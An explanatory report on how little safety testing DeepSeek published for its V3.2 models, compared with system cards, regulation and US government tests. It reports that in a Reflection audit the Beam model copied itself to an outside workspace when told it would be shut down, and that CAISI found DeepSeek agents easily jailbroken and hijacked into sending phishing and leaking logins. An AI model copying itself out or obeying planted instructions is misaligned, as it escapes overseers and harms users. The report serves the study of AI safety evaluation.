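# Safety reporting for DeepSeek-V3.2 and outside tests of DeepSeek models

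## The V3.2 models and the practice of safety reporting

DeepSeek is a Chinese artificial-intelligence company founded in Hangzhou in 2023 by Liang Wenfeng, the head of a hedge fund. It develops large language models, which are programs trained on trillions of words to predict text and can answer questions, write code or operate other software. Most of its models have open weights, which means anyone can download, run or modify their trained parameters, the numbers that store what a model has learned.

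Between September and December 2025, DeepSeek released three models under the name V3.2, with technical reports on their architecture, training and scores in mathematics, programming and similar tests. Those reports contain almost nothing about safety, whereas the leading American developers usually publish a document on tested risks with each major release. DeepSeek may have run safety tests that it did not publish. Outsiders can also measure how the models behave, because they have the weights.

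### The releases

DeepSeek released V3.2-Exp on 29 September 2025 as an experimental version of an existing model, V3.1-Terminus, with a different way of handling long texts. A standard model compares each new token (a word or piece of a word) with every token before it. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes the new design, in which a small added component scores the earlier tokens and the model attends only to the 2,048 with the highest scores. Processing long documents this way takes much less computation. DeepSeek deliberately kept the training of the two models closely matched, and they perform almost alike. Both score 85.0 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, for example. These similar scores don't show that safety results for one version apply to the other, because DeepSeek's comparison covers knowledge, reasoning, coding and tool use, and doesn't measure whether a model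 refuses harmful requests.

On 1 December 2025 DeepSeek (2025) announced two more models. V3.2, the official successor to the experimental version, went live in the company's app, on its website and through its API, which lets other companies' software call the model. V3.2-Speciale is a variant for longer reasoning. The two differ in post-training, which comes after a model has learned to predict text and shapes how it answers, reasons and refuses. For V3.2 DeepSeek mixed reasoning tasks, agent tasks (jobs the model carries out using tools) and what it calls human alignment data. It trained Speciale only on reasoning data and reduced the penalty for long answers. Models normally learn to refuse through alignment training, so a safety test of V3.2 is weak evidence about Speciale.

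All three models have 671 billion parameters, but only about 37 billion are active for any one token because the mixture-of-experts design routes each token through a few parts of the network. Willison (2025), in *DeepSeek-V3.2*, gives the total as 685 billion, probably because the download files contain more than the main model. The files for the original V3 included an extra module of 14 billion parameters. The models carry the MIT licence, which permits commercial use, modification and redistribution with hardly any conditions.

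Speciale's weights were available from the day of its release, although DeepSeek's December announcement described the model as "API-only for now" and DeepSeek served it from a temporary address that was to expire on 15 December. Willison, a software developer who tried both V3.2 models that day, listed them as open-weight models of 690 gigabytes each. A thank-you note from a user, amgadhasan's *Super Based!* (2025), has the same date and appears on Speciale's public page at Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. "API-only" evidently meant that DeepSeek did not offer Speciale in its own app or on its website.

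### What open weights change

Downloaded copies would keep working after the temporary address expired, even if DeepSeek deleted its files, and the licence lets their owners pass them on. A developer that finds a dangerous flaw in a closed model can patch or withdraw the model overnight. It can't do that to open weights that people have already downloaded, so any test that might stop a release has to come before it.

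Some safeguards against misuse are model-level, meaning that the model itself has been trained to refuse. Others are system-level, such as a filter that screens questions and answers on a company's website. System-level safeguards run on the company's servers, so anyone who runs the weights privately gets the model without them. That person can also weaken the model's refusals by fine-tuning, a short round of extra training on chosen examples.

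OpenAI accounted for this with gpt-oss, the open-weight family it released in August 2025. It fine-tuned the larger model as an attacker might, to make it better at biological and chemical work and at cyberattacks. Its internal advisory group concluded that even then the model did not reach the danger level that OpenAI's policy calls High.

### What a safety document contains

Developers publish safety test results in a system card, a document released with the model that covers its tested risks, behaviour and safeguards. Some call it a model card, which can be confusing because Hugging Face uses the same name for the page that accompanies any download. A system card usually builds on a frontier safety framework, a published policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

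Formats vary a good deal between companies, but a reasonably complete set of documents covers six items:

1. Dangerous-capability tests: how much the model could help someone who plans a biological, chemical or cyber attack.
2. Refusal and jailbreak tests: whether the model declines harmful requests, and whether it still declines when a user writes a prompt to get round the refusal (a jailbreak).
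3. Agent security: whether a model that works as an agent obeys instructions that an attacker has planted in a web page, email or file. The names for this attack are agent hijacking and indirect prompt injection.
4. Misalignment tests: whether the model deceives people, evades oversight or resists shutdown when nobody has asked it to.
5. Outside testing: who examined the model apart from its developer, and on what terms.
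6. A reasoned release decision: why the developer judged the results good enough.

Researchers usually report results on jailbreaks and hijacking as an attack success rate, the share of attempts or scenarios in which an attack works. The rate means little unless readers know whether it counts attempts or scenarios, because an attacker with 200 tries at each scenario can fail on 95% of the tries and still succeed at least once in every scenario.

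### An open-weight release with a safety chapter: Beam

The safety reporting for Beam, the first open model from the American company Reflection AI, covers all six items. Marshall (2026), in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*, reported the release of Beam's weights on 16 October 2026. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) has a safety chapter of about forty pages, but it is dated November, after the weights were released, so it is a better example of content than of timing.

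Much of the chapter concerns dangerous capabilities. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge about human pathogens, Beam answered 61% of the questions correctly; 31% is enough to beat the median expert biologist. Reflection also gave 20 people without a scientific education five hours to plan the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus. Ten used Beam and ten used the Chinese model Kimi K3. Seventeen of the 20 scored zero, though a trial this small provides little evidence about rare successes. In 50 hacking challenges from the security firm Irregular, Beam solved 9 of the 14 easy ones and failed the only expert one.

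Reflection rightly reports how Beam responds to both harmful and harmless requests, since a model that refused everything would look perfectly safe if tested only on harmful ones. Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones. In one test of agent hijacking, planted instructions succeeded in 3.1% of 949 episodes. A short warning in the prompt of Reflection's own agent software cut that to 0.3%. The warning is a system-level safeguard, so anyone who runs Beam in other software has to add it, and they can because Reflection published the full text.

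To test for misalignment, Reflection ran 320 automated audits. Each gave Beam a job to do and an unneeded opportunity to weaken some control over itself. Beam never resisted shutdown. In one scenario, however, it learned that it would be shut down before finishing its work and began copying itself to an outside workspace, typically after acknowledging that this was not allowed. The security firm Gray Swan, one of the outside testers, used an automated attacker that could make up to 200 attempts per scenario. The attacker succeeded in fewer than half of the biological and chemical scenarios. In the other domains, individual attempts seldom worked, but repeated attempts could still succeed in most scenarios.

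The release decision is the weakest part. Reflection rates Beam "Limited" in all four risk categories of its framework, meaning it adds nothing material to the threat from comparable open-weight models. On the pathogen test, Beam came first of 13 models, with about twice the expert reference score. That result might make a developer hesitate if judged by an absolute standard, but it counts for little under Reflection's relative standard because four other open models scored within a point of Beam. One of them was DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, a later model than V3.2. If every developer reasons this way, the baseline can keep rising without anyone judging the rise acceptable.

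### Whom the practice binds

System cards began as a company practice. In May 2024, sixteen companies put something like a public promise behind it by signing the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They agreed to publish a safety framework defining the risks they would consider intolerable, and to hold back a model if they could not keep its risks below those limits. Zhipu AI, now Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among the sixteen. MiniMax and 01.AI signed later, but DeepSeek did not.

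The European Union's AI Act goes further, requiring developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 operations (individual additions and multiplications). Under a code of practice from July 2025, developers can comply by writing a framework and reporting on each model to the EU's AI Office. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), by the evaluation nonprofit METR, is a sample framework for a hypothetical company, based mainly on the code's safety chapter. Signing the code is voluntary, but the legal duties apply either way. No Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories in August 2025.

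California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, a month after the release of V3.2. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework.

### How much computation V3.2 took

V3.2 probably falls under both thresholds. DeepSeek has not published its total training compute, but its documents contain enough information to estimate it. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, two to compute the prediction and four to work out how the parameters should change. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* uses the same approximation.

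The tokens accumulated over three generations of the model. OSAI Index's *DeepSeek V3* gives 14.8 trillion for the original V3. DeepSeek added about 0.84 trillion for V3.1, and then 2.1 billion and 943.7 billion in two further stages for V3.2. The sum is about 16.6 trillion, which gives

$$6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (16.6 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.7 \times 10^{24}$$

operations. Next comes reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a good score. In *DeepSeek-V3.2* the company puts its post-training budget at more than 10% of the pre-training cost. One tenth more brings the total to roughly 4 × 10^24, about two fifths of the European threshold and one twenty-fifth of the Californian one.

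The estimate is rough, mainly because "more than 10%" gives a minimum but no maximum. The figure is also a share of cost, which may differ from the share of operations, and it is unclear whether it includes the specialist models that DeepSeek trained to generate data for the final one. The formula also leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another, which was about 2% of the total in Beam's pre-training but could be more in V3.2's later stages, which used sequences of 128,000 tokens. Still, to reach 10^25 operations, the post-training would have had to take about 1.7 times as much computation as everything before it. That is unlikely, though DeepSeek's figures do not rule it out. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities warrant it.

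Size does not explain why Beam has a safety chapter and V3.2 has none. By the same formula, Beam's pre-training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, slightly less than V3.2's, and Beam also had a large reinforcement-learning run.

### The Chinese channel

Chinese law does require safety assessments, but they go to the regulator. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, a company whose generative AI service could sway public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China. The accompanying technical standard lists 31 risks, including subversion of state power, discrimination and breaches of privacy. Under the standard, a model should refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones.

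DeepSeek runs a public chatbot in China, so it has presumably been through this process and has results of some kind, which it need not publish. Those results might not cover what a system card would, because the standard focuses on unlawful or offensive content and the assessment applies to a service with its filters in place, not to the model weights alone.

Voluntary safety disclosure in China is limited. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed safety commitments through an industry alliance. These included promises on adversarial testing and transparency. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published a frontier risk framework with the consultancy Concordia AI in July 2025. In a survey that year, METR found twelve companies with published frontier safety policies, none of them Chinese.

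DeepSeek's marks in two public indexes reflect this. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, part of a December 2025 index, scores the company on a long list of possible disclosures. It draws mainly on documents about R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model of January 2025, so the marks describe the company's habits before V3.2. DeepSeek earned a point for listing the risks it considers and another for naming a method of reducing them. It got zero for publishing risk evaluations at release, for outside testing before release, for evidence that its mitigations work, and for risk thresholds. A developer can earn the points for outside testing and thresholds even by stating that it had no outside testing and uses no thresholds. DeepSeek's zeros on those two items therefore mean that it disclosed nothing either way, and it may still have run tests.

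The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, grades what companies do as well as what they disclose. It gave DeepSeek an F in July 2025 and a D that December, when the highest grade for any company was a C+. Meta and xAI, two American developers that do publish safety frameworks, also got a D in December.

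## What DeepSeek's documents say about safety, and the dispute over what they omit

The documents DeepSeek released with the V3.2 models in 2025 contain no results for any of the six items in a typical set of safety documents. The company published a short report on V3.2-Exp, a longer paper on V3.2 and Speciale, model pages on Hugging Face, and release announcements. It doesn't report any safety tests in them or explain why it judged the models safe to release, though a few passages come close to the subject.

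### The reports and model pages of 2025

In the V3.2-Exp report, DeepSeek compares the model with V3.1-Terminus on 14 benchmarks of knowledge, search, coding and mathematics. It promises large-scale testing "in real-world scenarios", but only to find weaknesses in the new attention design. DeepSeek reused the post-training data and methods of V3.1-Terminus, so V3.2-Exp had whatever safety training the older model had. For V3.2, DeepSeek kept the same sequence of training steps but added new kinds of task, which makes it harder to infer from the older models how V3.2 responds to harmful requests.

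The main evaluation in *DeepSeek-V3.2* lists 19 benchmarks, all of which measure capability. The word "refusal" appears once, in an appendix on the International Olympiad in Informatics. DeepSeek generated 500 candidate solutions to each problem and discarded those that contained a refusal or a statement that the model could not solve the problem. The three limitations the company acknowledges are that V3.2 has less world knowledge than closed models such as Gemini 3.0 Pro, needs more tokens to match their quality, and does worse on complex tasks.

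DeepSeek's reference list includes the system card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, a long safety document, but cites it only for a tool that clears old material from a model's context during a long task. Someone at DeepSeek had evidently opened the card, so unfamiliarity with such documents does not explain the omission.

Agent security is the most conspicuous gap, given what DeepSeek trained V3.2 to do. The training included about 85,000 agent tasks, and in about 50,000 of them the model used real web-search tools, which expose a model to hijacking. DeepSeek says the training improved "instruction-following robustness", meaning that the model follows its user's instructions more reliably in complicated settings, but it reports no test with instructions from an attacker.

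DeepSeek published the olympiad answers of *DeepSeek-V3.2* on the model's Hugging Face page so that others could verify them. The page's main warning is that the code that reads the model's output cannot process malformed text and needs better error handling before anyone uses it in a product. DeepSeek does disclose technical faults. In November 2025 it added a correction to the V3.2-Exp page after finding a bug in its demonstration code that could make the model perform worse. Its announcement of *DeepSeek-V3.2* deals with performance, prices and access. This focus was not new, since the OSAI Index had found nothing about biases, risks, limitations or intended uses on the page for the original V3.

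### What "human alignment" might mean

The V3.2 paper comes closest to discussing safety when it uses the phrase "human alignment", which it does not define. DeepSeek merged reasoning, agent and human alignment training into a single reinforcement learning stage because a model trained in separate stages tends to forget in later stages what it learned in earlier ones.

The training method does show how refusals could enter. For each prompt the model writes a group of answers, and a scoring system gives every answer a reward. Training then makes an answer more or less likely according to its advantage, which is its reward minus the average for the group:

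$$\hat{A}_i = R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)$$

In reasoning and agent tasks, fixed rules check whether the outcome is correct. In general tasks, which presumably include the alignment data, a second model scores each answer against a rubric for that prompt. Suppose a user asks for help with a poison, the rubric gives 1 for refusing and 0 for helping, and the model refuses in one of four answers. The refusal gets an advantage of 0.75 and the others each get −0.25, so the model becomes more likely to refuse.

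It is unknown whether V3.2 had any such prompts. DeepSeek has published none of the rubrics and has not disclosed the number or subjects of its alignment prompts. The phrase could cover refusing to help with weapons, keeping a polite tone, following Chinese rules on political content, or all of these, so it isn't evidence of any particular safeguard.

Speciale, trained "exclusively on reasoning data", probably refuses fewer harmful requests than V3.2. This is an inference from how it was trained, since rules that reward correct solutions give no credit for declining. It may still refuse some. Stanford CRFM quotes DeepSeek's admission that the web pages used to train the original V3 contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, some of which were probably refusals. It is also unclear whether "exclusively" applies to all of Speciale's post-training or just to the reinforcement learning.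 The released version of Speciale does not support tool calling, which limits its use as an agent.

### The technical documentation of 2026

DeepSeek (2026) later issued a seven-page document on V3.2 with the headings "Technical Documentation" and "Model Card". Its publication date is 17 April 2026, though its "updated" date is earlier, 6 January. Its fields cover the provider's name and the model's architecture, size, context length, distribution methods, licence, intended uses and training data. DeepSeek describes V3.2 as being for "everyday use", such as answering questions and general agent tasks. The document has no field for risks, limitations or safety tests.

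The row on acceptable use cites DeepSeek's terms of service for API customers, but only the permissive MIT licence for people who download the weights. DeepSeek can close the account of an API customer who breaks its terms, but it has no comparable control over someone who runs the weights privately.

The longest part of the document concerns data and discusses privacy in some detail. DeepSeek says that pre-training does not require personal information and that it excludes credit card numbers and other sensitive details from its sources. It acknowledges that some personal information may be included because the data set is so large, and describes screening to remove it. A small part of the question-and-answer data used in later training may come from what users typed, after encryption and anonymisation. The document has no comparable discussion of protecting people from the model's output.

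The layout of DeepSeek's "Model Card" closely resembles the model documentation form in the EU's code of practice, and the two share field names such as "model dependencies" and "technical means for model integration". The EU form also has fields for the training process, computation and energy use, largely for regulators who request them. DeepSeek's public document omits these fields. The EU form does not cover risk tests, which belong in a separate safety report to the AI Office that the code expects only for models with systemic risk. A developer could therefore complete the form without mentioning any dangers, so the title "Model Card" does not imply that the document includes the safety tests expected in a system card.

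The *Transparency* page on DeepSeek's website lists V3.2 and its successor V4, with a technical report and a model card for each. It does not list V3.2-Exp or Speciale.

V4 came out in April 2026, and its documentation shows that the omissions outlasted V3.2. DeepSeek (2026) used nearly the same form for it, again without risk tests. The technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), has sections on Chinese writing, search, office work and coding, but none on safety. For V4 the legal position is probably different. The larger version, V4-Pro, has 49 billion active parameters and trained on 33 trillion tokens, so the usual approximation gives

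$$6 \times (49 \times 10^{9}) \times (33 \times 10^{12}) \approx 9.7 \times 10^{24}$$

operations before post-training. Another 3% would carry it past the European threshold of 10^25, and DeepSeek's post-training budget for V3.2 was more than 10% of the pre-training cost. If V4-Pro did cross the line, the EU's safety duties presumably apply to it. DeepSeek could discharge most of them by reporting to the AI Office, without publishing anything.

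### Where DeepSeek has written about safety

DeepSeek has published a proper safety evaluation once, for its reasoning model R1. The company released R1 without one in January 2025, then included tests of refusals and jailbreaks in the supplement to a revised paper, published in *Nature* that September. *Nature*'s news story, *Secrets of DeepSeek AI model revealed in landmark paper*, reports that DeepSeek added details about the model's safety in response to the reviewers' comments.

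DeepSeek was fairly frank in the evaluation. It rated the safety of R1 alone as moderate, similar to OpenAI's GPT-4o, and rated the service higher with a separate risk-control system added. It warned that a jailbroken R1 could produce dangerous plans, that better reasoning could make such plans more workable, and that outsiders could weaken the safeguards by fine-tuning. Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025) quotes DeepSeek's acknowledgement that open release "introduces potential risks of misuse", and reports that the company advised developers using open models to add comparable safety measures. The V3.2 documents contain no such advice, although V3.2 reasons better than R1 and DeepSeek distributes it in the same way. The R1 tests are limited evidence about V3.2, which had different post-training.

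A second disclosure is a page on DeepSeek's website about how its models work. Chow reported the page's publication in the *South China Morning Post* article *DeepSeek sheds light on data collection for AI training*, and noted that Beijing was tightening its oversight of the industry at the time. DeepSeek says on the page that it has internal risk management, carries out "model safety assessments" and does red-team testing, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. It also says it builds "specialized safety data" to align its models with human values. The page gives no results and does not refer to a particular version. Its list of misuse risks includes privacy, copyright and bias, but not biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

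The V3.2 documentation repeats much of this page's text on data almost word for word, but it omits the description of filters that remove hate speech, pornography and violence from the training data, and the sentence about specialised safety data. DeepSeek may not have stopped doing either. The new document was shorter and had a different form, and the company may have cut whatever the form did not require. But someone who reads only the V3.2 documentation won't learn that DeepSeek has ever described safety training.

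### Unpublished tests

DeepSeek may have done more safety testing than it has published. Chang and Hsiao, in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, relayed a *South China Morning Post* report, based on unnamed sources, that the company had quietly completed an evaluation of "frontier" risks, including risks to public safety and social stability. The evaluation's scope and timing were unknown, and attempts to get a comment from DeepSeek failed. The article describes a September 2025 update to China's AI governance framework as recent, so the evaluation almost certainly came before the final V3.2 and probably concerned earlier models.

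This evidence is thin, but it is enough to show that a lack of published safety results doesn't prove a model was untested. R1 is another example. Its first paper contained no safety evaluation, but a substantial one appeared eight months later. DeepSeek may have had the results all along, or it may have run the tests because the journal's reviewers wanted them. V3.2 has not been through journal review. On the public evidence, DeepSeek does some safety testing, but nobody outside the company can tell whether it tested V3.2 for dangerous capabilities before releasing the weights.

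### Is the silence defensible?

Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), who writes a newsletter on AI, criticized the omission soon after the release in *DeepSeek v3.2 Is Okay And Cheap But Slow*. He found no safety tests in the paper, nor any statement that DeepSeek had run some or saw no need for them, and he called the company irresponsible. He also quoted David Manheim, an AI risk researcher, who found no mention of misuse or safety in the model card. The complaint is accurate about the V3.2 paper and card. It goes slightly too far if it means that DeepSeek never writes about safety, since the page on its website contains a general statement of the kind Mowshowitz wanted.

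Mowshowitz objected so strongly because nobody can undo the release. FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, makes the same point about V4-Pro in *Security Stress Test*: a working attack on an open-weight model can keep working indefinitely once people share it.

One reply is that V3.2 was not advanced enough to need a safety report. An unnamed reader argued below Mowshowitz's post that current models posed no special danger beyond making hackers somewhat better at hacking. Mowshowitz himself agreed that V3.2 was behind the leading models. DeepSeek's admission that the model lacks world knowledge also supports this reply, since help with a biological weapon depends partly on specialist knowledge. But DeepSeek advertised V3.2 as performing at the level of GPT-5, and OpenAI had treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High risk in biology and chemistry, as a precaution, and added safeguards.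 V3.2 might have needed the same caution if it really matched GPT-5. A short test could have shown whether it fell short in the relevant fields, which mathematics scores can't establish. Being less advanced also doesn't make V3.2 more secure as an agent, because a weaker model can be easier to hijack.

The reply also will not hold for long. In *DeepSeek-V4*, the company estimated that its model's reasoning trailed the best closed models by only three to six months, yet the paper still included no safety section.

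A better defence is that open weights let anyone run the tests. For example, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from NIST, the US standards institute, did not depend on DeepSeek's account of its own models. Outsiders can repeat such tests and check each other's results, which they can't fully do with a closed model because its developer may change it at any time. In that respect, a thoroughly tested open model could be better understood than a closed one with a polished system card.

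Outside testing comes too late to stop a release, however. DeepSeek offered Speciale through a temporary API "to support community evaluation & research", but it released the weights the same day, so the community's findings could not have affected the decision to release them. Testing is also expensive, since the standard launch command for V3.2-Exp runs the model on eight graphics processors, and fine-tuning it as a determined attacker might would take considerably more. Outsiders also lack the alignment data and rubrics, which would show what DeepSeek was trying to prevent. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at Hugging Face who reviewed the R1 paper, supports open release but wants developers to share their process too. Without a norm of sharing it, he told *Nature*, "it becomes very hard to evaluate whether these systems pose risks or not."

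Other defenders point to conditions in China. Another of Mowshowitz's readers suggested that the Communist Party handles concerns about technology companies privately, and that Chinese developers would keep safety work secret even if they did a lot of it. Sarah Sun, who directs the AI Governance Exchange, a nonprofit in Singapore, says in Chang and Hsiao's article that American companies publish risk assessments partly because it helps them raise money. A Chinese company that draws attention to its model's risks, she says, may have trouble with regulators and investors.

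Sun's account is plausible. If it is right, DeepSeek would stay silent whether its results were good or bad, so its silence would be poor evidence of neglect and equally poor grounds for trust. Reporting to the Chinese regulator doesn't help people abroad, who download only the weights and never see the results.

Chinese AI developers are also less uniformly secretive than the argument implies. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), published by the Shanghai AI Laboratory, assesses risks in seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and deception. The laboratory is state-backed and so faces less commercial pressure than DeepSeek, but its report shows that the authorities tolerate public discussion of severe risks. The company Moonshot AI included a short section on red-team tests in its technical report on the open-weight model Kimi K2 in July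 2025, five months before DeepSeek released V3.2. The section covered jailbreaks and harmful content and fell well short of a full system card, but it gave users something to check.

DeepSeek also signed the Chinese industry commitments of December 2024. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, read such pledges as a sign that Chinese and Western companies were moving toward similar standards. It is therefore fair to judge DeepSeek by a modest version of those standards. A page listing what DeepSeek had tested V3.2 for, and what it had decided not to test, would have answered much of Mowshowitz's complaint without revealing dangerous details.

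## US government tests of DeepSeek models

The best-known test results on DeepSeek models come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office within NIST, the US standards institute. On 30 September 2025, it published an evaluation of R1, R1-0528 (a May 2025 update of R1), and V3.1. It did not test V3.2-Exp, which had come out the day before, or V3.2 and Speciale, which came out two months later. Headlines such as Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) name the company but not the version, so readers could easily assume the results apply to DeepSeek's current model.

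NIST ties the evaluation to President Trump's AI Action Plan, which directs CAISI to evaluate advanced Chinese models. CAISI must also assess how widely people use foreign AI, how US and rival systems compare, and whether foreign models have security weaknesses or spread "malign foreign influence". This is why its DeepSeek evaluation covers prices, downloads and political bias as well as jailbreaks. The office was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025 and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

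CAISI does not appear to have evaluated V3.2 later either. NIST's list of CAISI publications included no such evaluation in early December 2026. CAISI's test of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, published on 12 December 2025, eleven days after the release of V3.2, still used V3.1 and the two versions of R1 for comparison. The next DeepSeek model it evaluated was V4 Pro. CAISI used results from 35 models, possibly including V3.2, to estimate V4 Pro's capabilities, but such an estimate does not cover refusals.

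### The evaluation of September 2025

CAISI compared the three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. Ticong (2025) reported in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that CAISI ran the DeepSeek models from downloaded weights rather than through DeepSeek's API.

In its jailbreak test, CAISI applied a common jailbreaking technique to overtly malicious requests. R1-0528 responded to 94% of the requests, compared with 8% for the US reference models. NIST calls R1-0528 DeepSeek's "most secure model", which implies that V3.1 did no better if CAISI gave it the same test. The test did not measure how often R1-0528 refuses harmful requests made without a jailbreak.

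In the hijacking test, the models worked as agents in a simulated environment that contained planted instructions. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as those running on the US frontier models. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and passed users' login details to the attacker.

A ratio of 12 could mean very different levels of danger. R1-0528 might have obeyed the attacker in 96% of cases and the US models in 8%, or the rates might have been 12% and 1%. A company deciding whether to let an agent read its email would want to know the actual rates. If the ratio compares two average rates, the US average can be at most about 8%, because the rate for R1-0528 can't exceed 100%.

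DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the US models did. In its December test of Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI measured the average share of the party's talking points that a model's answers agreed with. In Chinese, R1-0528 and Kimi K2 Thinking both agreed with about 26% of them. Kimi's figure in English was only 7%, so the language of the question can matter a good deal. CAISI had enlarged its set of questions since September, so the 26% can't be used as DeepSeek's rate in the earlier fourfold comparison.

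The capability gap was widest in hacking and software engineering, where the best US model solved over 20% more tasks than V3.1. In results CAISI published in December, GPT-5 scored 73.5% on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and V3.1 scored 40.0%. Their scores on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro were nearly the same, at 89.8% and 89.0%. The hacking results affect how to interpret the jailbreak figure, because a model that complies with a request for help with a cyberattack does less harm if it is bad at hacking.

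NIST updated its page on the evaluation on 20 November 2025 without noting what had changed. The main comparisons evidently stayed the same, since the page still includes three figures that Axios reported in early October: hijacking was 12 times as likely, misleading political answers were four times as common, and GPT-5-mini cost 35% less than the best DeepSeek model for the same results.

### How far the results apply to V3.2

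DeepSeek developed V3.2 from V3.1, by way of V3.1-Terminus and V3.2-Exp. The most quoted security figures, the 94% and the factor of 12, come from tests of R1-0528, which DeepSeek developed from the original V3 on a separate branch. R1-0528 is therefore less closely related to V3.2 than V3.1 is, and its figures apply to V3.1 only by the inference that V3.1 was no more secure.

The results are most likely to apply to V3.2-Exp, because it kept the post-training of V3.1-Terminus. If V3.1 was easy to jailbreak in September 2025, V3.2-Exp probably was too, unless DeepSeek had fixed the problem in the Terminus revision.

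The inference is much weaker for the final V3.2, because it had far more reinforcement learning. R1 and R1-0528 share a base model and differ mainly in that R1-0528 had further post-training, yet in CAISI's figures the Cybench score rose from 16.7% to 35.5%, and the score on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, rose from 25.4% to 44.6%. The MMLU-Pro score hardly changed. These scores measure capability, but there is no reason to think that refusals are more stable than hacking skill when a developer changes the training that shapes both.

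It is also unclear whether V3.2 would have done better or worse. Its "human alignment" data may have taught it to refuse more requests. Its training with web-search tools may have made it better at ignoring irrelevant text in what it reads, or more likely to follow instructions it finds there. It is reasonable to guess that V3.2 shared some of the weakness, but the 94% figure can't be assumed to hold for it. The results are even weaker evidence about Speciale, and the hijacking figure does not directly apply to that model because it cannot call tools.

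### V4 Pro and the eight-month lag

CAISI (2026) tested V4 Pro, the larger version of V3.2's successor, in April 2026 and published capability and cost results on 1 May. Its main conclusion was that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading US models. CAISI published no results on refusals, jailbreaks or hijacking.

To get a single measure of ability from many benchmarks, CAISI borrowed a method from school testing called item response theory. The method treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. Model $i$ has an ability $\theta_i$, task $j$ has a difficulty $\delta_j$, and the probability that the model solves the task is

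$$p_{ij} = \sigma(\theta_i - \delta_j), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a task solves it half the time. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results, then converts the abilities to a scale on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by $10^{460/400}$, or about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of tasks that V4 Pro solves half the time. The model closest to V4 Pro in overall performance was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

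In DeepSeek's own benchmark results, V4 Pro performed as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. Some scores from CAISI's suite show where the disagreement comes from.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench: rewriting programs in another language (private) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2: abstract puzzles (semi-private set) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
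| CTF-Archive-Diamond: hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| SWE-Bench Verified: fixing software bugs | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond: graduate-level science | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| PUMaC 2024: school competition mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |

V4 Pro does nearly as well as the others on the last three, which are public, and much worse on the first three. This may be because its training data included public questions or others very like them, or because the mathematics test is too easy to separate good models. The hacking score is less certain than it looks, because CAISI estimated it from a subset of the challenges.

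CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, so it could not have used the results to pick benchmarks that made DeepSeek look bad. Its estimate that V4 lags by eight months still depends on how it weighted the subjects. It weighted hacking, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics equally, and giving mathematics more weight would have shortened the lag. DeepSeek's estimate of three to six months covers only V4's reasoning, so it does not directly contradict CAISI's estimate, which covers all five subjects.

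Other evaluators have measured the gap in hacking ability alone, using other open-weight models. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, estimated a gap of four to seven months for GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. It had previously found a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, found a gap of six to seven months for the later GLM-5.3.

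CAISI found V4 Pro to be about as capable as GPT-5, and more capable than any Chinese model it had tested before. DeepSeek had advertised V3.2 as a match for GPT-5, but if V4 Pro was a real advance on V3.2, then V3.2 probably fell short of GPT-5 on CAISI's mix of tasks. That makes it somewhat less likely that V3.2 needed the precautions OpenAI took with GPT-5 in biology and chemistry. CAISI's finding makes it more likely that V4 Pro needed them.

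DeepSeek had also become more competitive on price. V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest US match, on five of seven benchmarks. It ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

### The hijacking and safeguard tests of 2026

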